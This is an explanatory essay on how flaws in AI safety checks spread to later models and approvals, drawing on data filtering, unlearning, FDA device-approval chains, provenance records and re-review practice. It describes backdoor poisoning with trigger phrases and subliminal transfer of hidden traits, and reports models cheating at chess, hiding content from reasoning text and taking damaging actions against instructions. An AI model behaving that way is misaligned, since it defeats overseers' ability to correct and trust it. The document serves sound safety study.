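*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a message board where people exchange fake sexual images of real people made without their consent. Nearly all the AI models for sexual content that users shared there were on a single archive site. The original host had deleted 63% of these at least once, but they were still available to download. This shows that a determined user can often still find a deleted model, but the figure can't be used to estimate how many deleted models survive in general, because the archive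 exists to preserve models that other sites have removed.

Kamachee and colleagues nevertheless argue that removal is useful even after copies exist, because most people use what is easy to find, and extra effort and delay therefore prevent some of the harm. This is a good reason for a sharing site to delete a defective model, but deletion only slows the spread. A developer who has published a model's weights can no longer suspend the model during a re-review, so the thorough check has to come before publication.

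### Whether the model is defective

It is hard to say how much the abuse images contributed to what Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce. Fortune (2023) reports that the Stanford group thought the images were probably influencing image generators, even though they were a tiny fraction of the dataset. But the model also learned from much legal pornography and from ordinary pictures of children, and a generator can combine things it learned separately. Removing only the 2,236 links might therefore have changed its abilities very little. Retraining the same model on the version of Re-LAION-5B that keeps most of the adult content could test this.

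The campaigners in IEEE Spectrum make a different objection, that even harmless uses of such a model revictimize the children whose images helped to train it. If they are right, the defect lies in how Runway made the model, so no test of its outputs could show that the model is acceptable. They want sharing sites to refuse such models until their makers have rebuilt them without the abuse images. A cheaper remedy than rebuilding might be enough for someone who cares only about outputs.

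### Retraining on filtered data

Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, released a more carefully filtered successor, Stable Diffusion 2.0, in November 2022. The company had used LAION's own filter to remove adult images from the training data. Kamachee and colleagues later counted the modified versions of Stable Diffusion on Civitai that were tagged for sexual or otherwise explicit content, and found 37,075 based on the first generation and 186 based on the second.

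Filtering probably made the second generation much less useful for this purpose, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect. The old model was still free to download, so people who wanted sexual images had little reason to adapt the new one. Some users said the community had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't produce such images. A clean successor reduces harm only to the extent that people switch to it, and the people most likely to cause harm had the strongest reason to keep using the old model.

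The third generation, Stable Diffusion XL, had 19,015 such versions. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI resumed training on sexual content after users complained. A company spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that Stability AI had used filtered data and "robust safeguards" in its later models. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the description of a 2024 version mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data", a phrase that *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) calls vague.

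A controlled experiment gives better evidence about filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They gave one model unfiltered text and removed material on potentially dangerous biology from the text for others. Their filter worked in two stages:

- A program searched every document for terms typical of such material, such as "pathogen". It passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
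- A small language model read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything that the first had caught, about 8% of documents.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons but are not themselves dangerous. This test was also flawed, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

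The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to learning the removed material later. The researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, and the resistance lasted for up to 10,000 training steps. They estimated that this was more than ten times as much training as the best methods for removing knowledge after training could withstand. However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a well-funded attacker could go much further.

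Filtering data before training takes relatively little computing power, but a developer who repairs a filter after training must train the model again. Retraining takes about 120 times as much computing power as running the second stage of the filter. OpenAI declined to retrain GPT-3.

A developer's statement that it filtered the data doesn't show that the filter worked. Alibaba's technical report on the video generator Wan 2.1 has one sentence about filtering out inappropriate content. Yet Wan models produced about two-thirds of the AI videos that Cui and colleagues collected in early 2026, judging by an automatic detector. Some users had probably trained the missing ability back in, which Kamachee and colleagues say is always possible with enough effort. Among the developers of ten popular open video models, they found none that reported testing for this before release.

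### Unlearning and output filters

Unlearning is further training meant to remove something a model has learned. It takes far less compute than retraining, so it is an obvious choice for a developer who discovers a flaw in a data filter after the model has been trained.

O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, on their unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of other text alone. In ordinary tests it worked about as well as filtering. But when the researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology, the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents could accidentally restore the unwanted knowledge.

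Earlier research by Jain and colleagues suggests a reason. They found that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and rarely changes the ability itself. A reviewer who retests a model straight after unlearning can therefore approve it while it still contains most of what its developer wanted to remove. The reviewer needs to train the model a little more and then test it again.

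Researchers are working on methods that last longer. Kamachee and colleagues cite one for image generators that withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual images while still allowing the generator to learn from harmless ones. They consider most current methods brittle but still worth using, because such methods make casual misuse harder.

Teaching a model falsehoods to displace the knowledge worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology texts with errors, then mixed the altered texts into the later part of training. This gave no clear benefit beyond filtering, and the filtered models often did better on the biology questions with these texts than without them. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess.

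Unlearning did have one advantage over filtering. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies, for instance through a web search. When the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered ones answered well, while those with circuit breaking did not. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but none of the models withstood an attacker who trained the model further and then supplied the passage.

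An output filter blocks harmful answers or images without changing the model. The first Stable Diffusion models came with one, but users who downloaded them could switch it off. Filters work better when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because one change then applies to every user, as with Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5. The developer still has to make the filter strong enough. Grok's image editor runs on its developer's servers, but in late 2025 people used it to make up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

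| Remedy | Cost | What stays in the model | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on filtered data | A full training run | Whatever the repaired filter misses | Lasts unless someone trains the model at length on the missing material |
| Unlearning | A short extra training run | Probably much of the original knowledge | A little further training may undo it |
| Output filter | Some computing power for every request | Everything it learned | Users can switch it off |

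All three remedies apply to the developer's own copy or to a new release. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that many older models whose makers never filtered for abuse images are still easy to get.

### How little a filter has to miss

For some filter faults, the number of bad documents matters more than their share of the dataset. Developers often describe a filter's mistakes as a share, which can make them sound negligible. The matched links, for example, were 0.000038% of LAION-5B.

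In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

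A hundred planted documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size. Extra clean text did not dilute their effect, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest and the planted documents were therefore a far smaller share of its training tokens, about 0.00016%.

Suppose a filter catches 99% of planted documents. An attacker who publishes 25,000 can expect 250 to get through. An attacker who can test the filter first may learn to write documents that pass, and then needs to publish only about 250. Either way, making the dataset larger does not make the model safer, and it gives an attacker more places to plant text.

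Random sampling would probably miss the planted documents. A sample of 30,000 from 500 million documents has about a 1.5% chance of including any of the 250. A targeted search could look for documents that the filter's flaw would have let through, especially groups that share an unusual phrase. Testing the trained model is unlikely to reveal the fault unless the tester uses the trigger.

The experiment tested a simple and fairly harmless behavior, producing gibberish, and the researchers did not know whether the result would hold for much larger models or for more complicated behavior, such as writing insecure code. The planted documents also all trained the same behavior. Documents that a filter misses by accident are usually more varied, and a few hundred of them may have little combined effect. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search must have missed some relevant biology texts, yet their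 filtered models still learned very little of the subject.

A small hole in a filter is more worrying if somebody could have exploited it. If a filter for dangerous biology missed a few hundred scattered articles, the developer can probably leave the model in use and test it for that knowledge. But if the hole let anyone on the internet insert text of their choice into the training data, good results on ordinary tests are weak evidence that nobody did.

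## How a flaw passes to later approvals and later models

A mistaken approval can affect products and models that never went through the flawed check. Regulators sometimes accept a new product because it resembles an approved one, and AI developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones. Either practice can pass a fault on, even after someone has repaired the check that missed it.

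### Medical devices approved by resemblance

Most medical devices enter the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate, but rarely has to provide clinical evidence. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that equivalence shows only that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate is dangerous, an equally dangerous device can pass.

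Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the predicates of 77 meshes that FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh had 33 ancestors over seven generations. Nearly all the devices in the family tree descended from six meshes sold before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to prove that such devices were safe.

Three of the ancestors were recalled for serious flaws in their design or materials. By then each had been on the market for three to five years, and they had 24, 13 and 10 descendants, with some overlap. Of the 74 new meshes with a known predicate, 12 descended from at least one of the three. Those 12 don't necessarily have the same flaws, because a manufacturer may have changed the faulty part.

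Two studies published in JAMA in January 2023 tested whether a device is more likely to be recalled if its predicate was recalled. One of them, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, examined 156 devices that had a class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of these (44%) had a predicate that also had a class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

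Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, studied 35,176 devices, of which 11.4% had a class I or class II recall by the end of 2020. The risk of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls than for those that cited none (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8). Only about 280 devices cited three or more such predicates. Recalls were also somewhat more common among devices with newer predicates, whose faults have had less time to appear.

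Herper (2023), in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, reports the FDA's reply that there had been fewer than 150 such recalls in five years, compared with more than 120,000 devices that had used the pathway. A large relative risk can be a small absolute risk. For example, if 0.5% of comparable devices had a class I recall, 6.4 times that rate would be 3.2%.

### Whether the predicate causes the recall

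Some types of device are more dangerous than others. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices approved through FDA's stricter route, which requires clinical trials, had a hazard of high-risk recall 7.3 times that of 510(k) devices. This is presumably because FDA requires trials for the riskiest devices, not because trials make devices more dangerous. Similarly, a heart pump and its descendants may all be recalled because heart pumps are hard to make safely. Comparing similar devices reduces this problem only if the matching accounts for how dangerous each device is.

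The same company may also have made both devices in one badly run factory, or one recall may have prompted people to look harder for faults in related products. Eric Henry, who advises companies at the law firm King & Spalding, notes in *Expert* (Schmitt, 2023) that a predicate can be safe when a manufacturer cites it and be recalled years later because of a change to the product. The company may also have fixed an earlier fault by the time anyone cites the device.

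These doubts matter most for a decision such as barring manufacturers from citing recalled devices as predicates, which would reduce recalls only to the extent that predicates actually pass on their faults. They matter less when a regulator is choosing which old approvals to re-review, because that requires only a good predictor of recalls, and having a recalled predicate seems to be one.

A ban would also often come too late. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before FDA cleared the next device. In the other cases, FDA could not have rejected the new device on that ground and would have had to re-examine it once the predicate's fault came to light.

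Manufacturers do not have to disclose that a predicate is under recall, according to the University of Minnesota, where one of the researchers works. FDA's nonbinding draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, advises manufacturers to choose predicates without a design-related recall. FDA lists the draft on its agenda as "under construction", not among the guidance it plans to finalize.

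Similar chains are forming among medical devices that use AI. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 155 such devices that FDA cleared by this route in 2024. They relied on 141 different main predicates, 91 of which used AI. When several of the new devices shared a predicate, FDA had typically cleared that predicate only 1.4 years earlier.

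### Arguing from earlier models

Anthropic reasons similarly in its April 2026 report. It treats the clean record of its earlier models as evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, but gives that record less weight than before because the jump in ability is larger. It places this evidence last among three reasons for trusting its training process, behind its monitoring of the training data and its finding that the training tasks do not reward seeking power.

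A simple formula shows why the size of the jump matters. Let q be the chance that the earlier model has a defect, given everything known about it. Let h be the chance that the next model inherits such a defect, and n the chance that it develops one of its own. The chance that the next model is defective is then

qh + (1 − qh)n

In the table, h is 80% throughout.

| Situation | Earlier model defective (q) | New defect (n) | Next model defective |
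|---|---|---|---|
| Small step from a model with a good record | 2% | 1% | 2.6% |
| Same step, but the earlier model's check was flawed | 20% | 1% | 16.8% |
| Large jump from a model with a good record | 2% | 10% | 11.4% |

If a new model differs greatly from the earlier one, even proof that the earlier model was sound would only reduce the risk from 11.4% to 10%. If the difference is small, the risk depends almost entirely on how well someone examined the earlier model. When that check was flawed, a developer who argues that the new model is safe because it resembles the earlier one repeats the mistake, however carefully they compare the two.

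The argument from an earlier model to a new one is therefore sound when the two are similar in the ways that matter and the evidence about the earlier model would have revealed a defect. Anthropic's version is better than a bare claim of equivalence because it relies on how earlier models behaved in use. But the reasoning-text errors affected both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so finding no difference between them would be weak evidence about the harm those errors did.

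Experience with earlier models also didn't prepare Anthropic for one of Mythos Preview's faults. The model sometimes ignored instructions and took potentially damaging actions to get around obstacles. Anthropic had seen loosely similar behavior in training but couldn't tell how it would carry over to real work, and didn't know the level of risk when it first let staff use the model. Anthropic says its conclusions don't automatically extend to similar future models, and that it will probably repeat the analysis for training runs that could change those conclusions.

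Small differences can also add up. The FDA has cleared heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established ones, because each comparison allowed some change. Ten model releases could each differ little from the one before, yet the tenth could be very different from the only one anybody tested thoroughly. Comparing each release with that thoroughly tested model, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the drift.

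### Training on earlier models' outputs

Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts that earlier Claude models had written, and those models had learned from still older ones. Anthropic traces the chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning text. It calls this the main indirect pressure it knows of on how Mythos Preview's reasoning looks.

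Suppose an old model learned to cheat without mentioning it. A new model that imitates its transcripts may learn to do the same. Fixing the scoring code that caused the problem does not change those transcripts, so the developer would have to find and remove the affected ones, or replace them with transcripts from a model that never had the fault.

OpenAI also sometimes trains models on outputs from earlier ones. In its review of OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning text, Redwood Research was moderately concerned that this practice would make faults hard to fix, because later models learn so much from earlier, flawed ones. Some effects on the earlier models' reasoning may be very hard to find afterward. Redwood thought this inheritance could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. One reader suggested that imitating any reasoning text, even a sound model's,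 might teach a model to make its reasoning look nice, but guessed that the effect was usually small.

Anthropic acknowledges that training on a wide range of a model's transcripts often passes that model's tendencies to future models. But its assessment of whether Mythos Preview might poison its successors' training data covers only deliberate sabotage. Anthropic expects that future safety work will probably account for accidental inheritance. This leaves the problem to whoever reviews the next model, and a reviewer who looks mainly for changes from the previous model will miss a fault that both share.

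### Subliminal learning

A developer might try to solve the problem by deleting every transcript that shows the fault. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat part of it:

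1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that refers to the trait or contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
4. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal and compare its answers with those of a control student, whose lists came from a model without the trait.

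Cloud and colleagues found that the student often acquired the teacher's preference. They also tested harmful tendencies, and used code and reasoning text as training data.

van der Weijden and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 answers and confirmed the basic result. The effect could be very large. A version of the model Qwen named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher with that preference, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. A third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal.

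The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's lists from the control lists, and it scored 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A reviewer who read the data would probably have approved it.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for traits more worrying than a preference for an animal. The researchers set up a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. The researchers also gave the students the teacher's probabilities for each next token, so the students had more to learn from than the numbers alone.

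In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such questions and never for questions with men's names. Someone who tested this student without using a woman's name would have found nothing wrong.

### When hidden traits pass on

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their explanation is that two copies of one model have the same internal structure, so training one to imitate the other's outputs also makes it more like the other in ways unrelated to those outputs.

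Later work found that a shared base helps a lot but is not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was, and the typical increase in probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among these, in percentage points |
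|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A model built from scratch should therefore inherit much less through hidden signals than an update to an existing model. Unfortunately, reviewers are also most likely to approve a modest update, because it resembles the last release. A new base model protects less when the training data is ordinary text, which can show a habit openly. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through text, even after filtering.

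It is less clear how often any of this happens in a developer's normal training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues, however, found it after training a whole model, though a much smaller one.

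Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appeared only when the student had the same background instructions as in training. In one setting, students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with those instructions and 12.9% without instructions, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The researchers conclude that the channel is fragile. This makes re-reviewing a model harder, because a test with slightly different instructions could miss a trait that customers will see.

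Testing the teacher also does not fully reveal what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues gave teachers the same preference using documents written in different ways. First-person statements produced a stronger preference in the teacher than third-person ones, but the student picked up less of it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students may acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. A re-review that checks only for the exact fault found in the old model could therefore approve a successor with a close variant of it.

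Researchers are developing ways to find inherited traits without knowing in advance what they are. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for detecting and blocking them during training, but tests it on only one model. The method also assumes that a trait appears consistently across tasks, so it may not work for hidden triggers like the women's names. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits from the changes that training made to the student. This could help with re-review because it requires access to the model's weights but not the old training data.

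### One flawed approval with three descendants

Suppose model A passed a flawed check and has a 20% chance of being defective. Its developer trained models B and C partly on A's outputs, and model D partly on B's. A defect in one model has a 50% chance of passing to each model trained on its outputs. The developer now re-reviews A with a check that catches half of all defects. The table leaves out any defects that the later models developed on their own.

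| Model | Chance of the defect before re-review | If the re-review finds it in A | If the re-review finds nothing in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100% | 11% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 6% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 6% |
| D | 5% | 25% | 3% |

One flawed approval has put four models in doubt. If every model had three direct successors, the number would reach 40 after three generations.

If A is defective, there is a 75% chance that B or C has inherited the defect. Retiring A therefore only reduces the chance that at least one model in use has the defect from 20% to 15%. Waiting for new models to replace A does not remove the remaining risk, because those models may have inherited the defect.

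Re-reviewing A first still makes sense, even if nobody uses it any more, because the result changes the estimates for all the others. If A is defective, B and C should be re-reviewed next. Even if B then passes, it would still have a 33% chance of being defective, and D a 17% chance, because the check misses half of all defects.

The family can also include models that never trained on A's outputs. In April 2026, Anthropic was using Opus 4.6 to review proposed changes to its code. If an approved model has a blind spot, it can miss faults in the work it reviews, although people also review most of Anthropic's important code. A list of A's descendants should therefore include the work A checked as well as the models that learned from A.

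## Records and reviewers needed to reopen an approval

A developer can list the descendants of a faulty model only if somebody recorded what each model learned from and what work it checked. To find the items that a flawed check passed, the developer also needs to know which version of the check examined each one.

In the earlier example, re-checking all 970 approved items found one missed defect for about every 51 items checked. Suppose records show that the fault affected only 200 of them, perhaps because the faulty version ran for just a few weeks, and that these 200 include all 20 missed defects. The repaired check still finds 19 of the defects, but now finds one for about every 11 items checked, and it raises about four false alarms instead of 19. Suspending the items is also easier to justify, because a defective item has to do only nine times as much harm as the absence of a sound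 one, instead of 48 times.

Records can be wrong, though. If five of the 20 defects are really among the other 770 items, a random sample of 100 of those items has about an even chance of including at least one defect. A developer who uses records to narrow a re-review should also re-check some of the items the records appear to clear.

### What an approval record should hold

| What to record | Why a reviewer needs it later |
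|---|---|
| A fingerprint of the exact item | To confirm that the item in use is the one that passed |
| The data and earlier models it came from | To trace a fault to other items |
| The version and settings of each check, including failed attempts | To find out which items the fault affected and how many tries each one took |
| Raw outputs and the grader's decision on each | To mark the old answers again without a new run |
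| The reasons for approval | To judge whether the approval stands without the faulty test |
| Who uses the item or has built on it | To warn them, and to estimate the cost of a suspension |

Some records take only one line, such as a note of the test's version, which would have settled which form of SWE-bench produced GPT-4o's 19% score. Raw outputs take more space but can save far more work, and they let CAISI search its old tests for cheating.

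The public reasons for a decision may be less useful than the internal ones. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the internal version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR, which read the internal version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. A reviewer with only the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

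### Hashes and signatures

Developers usually identify a file by its cryptographic hash, a short number that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and it should be practically impossible to construct another file with the same hash. A large model consists of many files, so the developer hashes each one, lists the results in a manifest, and hashes the manifest. Anyone can later repeat the calculation on the model in use and compare the hashes.

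A hash alone doesn't show who recorded it. For that, the developer signs the manifest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly this list. Several tools build on this idea:

- Model signing, a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the finished files of a model. NVIDIA signs models in its own catalog this way.
- in-toto covers the steps that produced the files. A project's owner signs a plan that names each step and who may perform it. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A verifier then confirms that the inputs of each step match the outputs of the one before, so that nobody swapped a file in between.
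- SLSA grades how far people can trust a record of how software was built. At its first level the record exists. At the second, the service that built the software signs it. At the third, the service also keeps the signing key away from the people whose software it builds, so they can't easily forge a record.

Suppose a developer kept such records for data filtering, training and testing, and then discovered a bug in the filter. It could search for the faulty filter's hash to find the datasets that the filter had produced. It could then search for the hashes of those datasets to find the training runs that used them and the models those runs produced.

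Software developers already use signed build records, which the package libraries npm and PyPI support. AI developers can sign a finished model, but few publish signed records of the data, training and tests behind it.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the key, possibly a thief, signed particular files. It doesn't prove that the signer told the truth or mentioned the failed attempts. OpenAI could have signed every step of GPT-3's data filtering, and the filter would still have had its bug. Hashes identify only exact copies. Adapting a model changes its files, so searching a sharing site for the original's hashes will not find the adapted versions.

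A developer can publish the hash of a confidential test record on the day it releases a model. An outside reviewer who sees the record two years later can use the hash to check whether anyone has altered it since the release.

### Dataset manifests and canary strings

A dataset manifest lists each document with its hash, its source, and the version of the filter that passed it. After repairing the filter, the developer runs it on everything the old version passed and gets a list of documents that should have been rejected. If the manifest also records when each document was used in training, the developer can tell whether a model was trained on the bad ones near the end, when little training remained to weaken their effect.

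The image fingerprints that let LAION re-check its dataset were a partial record of this kind. Such records are small, since 32-byte hashes for all 5.8 billion images would take up about 190 gigabytes.

Canary strings help keep test questions out of training data. The makers of a test put the same unique string of characters in every file, and developers remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on the test. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes several weaknesses. Many tests have no string, and people who copy questions to another website can easily leave it out. Test makers often take their questions from older material that never had one. A model can also learn the string from a web page that discusses it, without seeing any of the questions.

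Developers can also search the training data directly and publish how much of each test they find. Zhang and colleagues looked at the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Only nine models came with enough information to judge the overlap between training data and tests. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published their methods and findings. Three more developers supplied information after the researchers contacted them.

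Publishing an overlap figure doesn't make it correct. Zhang and colleagues scored developers on disclosure and did not assess whether each method worked. GPT-4 is among the nine because OpenAI published an analysis. OpenAI had reported no contamination in its test on Codeforces programming problems, but in a later test GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

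If a developer discloses nothing, outsiders have to infer the overlap between a model's training data and a test from the model's behavior. One method compares the probability the model assigns to the test's questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in a shuffled order. A clearly higher probability for the published order suggests that the model has memorized the test file. Such methods can miss material that appeared only a few times in training, and a developer could train a model to hide what it has memorized.

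### Tracking what each conclusion depends on

Hashes help people find the items that a flawed check passed. To decide what to do about an approval, they also need to know how much it depended on that check. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program for a similar problem, a "truth maintenance system", which recorded the reasons for each conclusion a reasoning program reached.

Doyle's system stores every belief with one or more justifications. A justification lists other beliefs that must hold and, optionally, beliefs that must not hold. The system accepts a belief if at least one of its justifications is satisfied. When the system stops accepting a belief, it follows the links to everything that relied on that belief and checks again which of those beliefs to accept.

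Suppose a developer believes that a model lacks a dangerous ability, for two separate reasons:

1. The model scored below the danger threshold on a test, and the test's grader works.
2. An outside laboratory examined the model by hand and found nothing, and nobody has since reported a contrary case.

If the grader is faulty, the first justification fails, but the second still supports the conclusion. If someone then reports a contrary case, the conclusion is no longer supported. If the outside laboratory had also relied on the faulty grader, both justifications would fail at once. Writing the links down exposes such a shared weakness before anything goes wrong. In 1986 Johan de Kleer extended the idea with a system that stores, for each conclusion, the sets of assumptions sufficient to support it. A developer with such a list could check in advance which approvals would lose their support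 if a particular grader failed.

Simple forms of dependency tracking are in everyday use. GitHub warns developers when a library their project depends on has a known security hole, and the reference manager Zotero flags retracted papers in a user's collection. Neither tool checks whether the user's own conclusion still holds.

Safety engineers use a more elaborate structure called a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Companies traditionally wrote one before putting a system into service. In 2015 Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which engineers would keep updating while the system was in use. In 2024 Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI. Their proposed system ties claims to measured indicators and alerts people when a measurement no longer supports a claim.

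Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside audits to work in a similar way. An audit's findings would state the assumptions behind them and lapse automatically when an important assumption failed. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and software would watch for faster changes. The paper warns that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. (Some of its many contributors work for organizations that carry out such assessments.)

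Automatic lapsing could easily withdraw too many approvals. If a safety case rests on 40 assumptions and each independently has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 87%. A rule that withdrew approval after any failure would therefore suspend most such models every year. Doyle's system avoids this when a conclusion has a second justification, but it treats each belief as either accepted or not, whereas most evidence about AI models is a matter of degree. A failed assumption should usually prompt a person to review the approval, and approval should lapse automatically only when the whole argument depends on that assumption, which is true of only a few.

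Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. If she is right, developers would have to write down their claims before any system could track what those claims depend on. OpenAI has begun to write safety cases, but updating them automatically is still only a proposal.

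### When developers re-assess released models

Current practice is less systematic. Anthropic records changes to a system card in the card itself, as it did when it clarified how it had treated Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning text. However, developers often find faults while assessing a newer model, as happened with the larger training error in Opus 4.6. They then have to remember to update the older card too.

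In May 2026, METR published both the original and an updated version of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, with a list of the differences, so readers can see which judgment changed and when (METR 2026). It also promised a further update if Anthropic changed the public report in a way that affected METR's opinions.

Developers' safety policies mostly call for a new assessment when the model or its use changes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers existing models when the conditions of their deployment change significantly. OpenAI also reviews its list of severe risks periodically, or when it learns something significant. The framework calls for occasional in-depth studies to validate the quicker automated tests that OpenAI runs on frequent releases. These studies are a good way to discover a flawed check, but that passage doesn't cover what would happen to models that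 had already passed.

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy promised tests every three months, but its wording covered only training and fine-tuning. An employee later called this a drafting error and said the tests were meant to continue after release.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, comes closer to a rule about flawed checks. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. A faulty test could meet this condition if the justification relied heavily on it. The code also requires updates at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

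### Who can reopen an approval

Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Largely the same people would therefore grant an approval and reopen it. Outsiders have less reason to defend the original decision, but until recently they usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind an attack by OpenAI's models on the website Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

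Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common procedures for them, including how to settle disputes and when assessors may publish.

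The table compares three of the arrangements. Apollo's terms come partly from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

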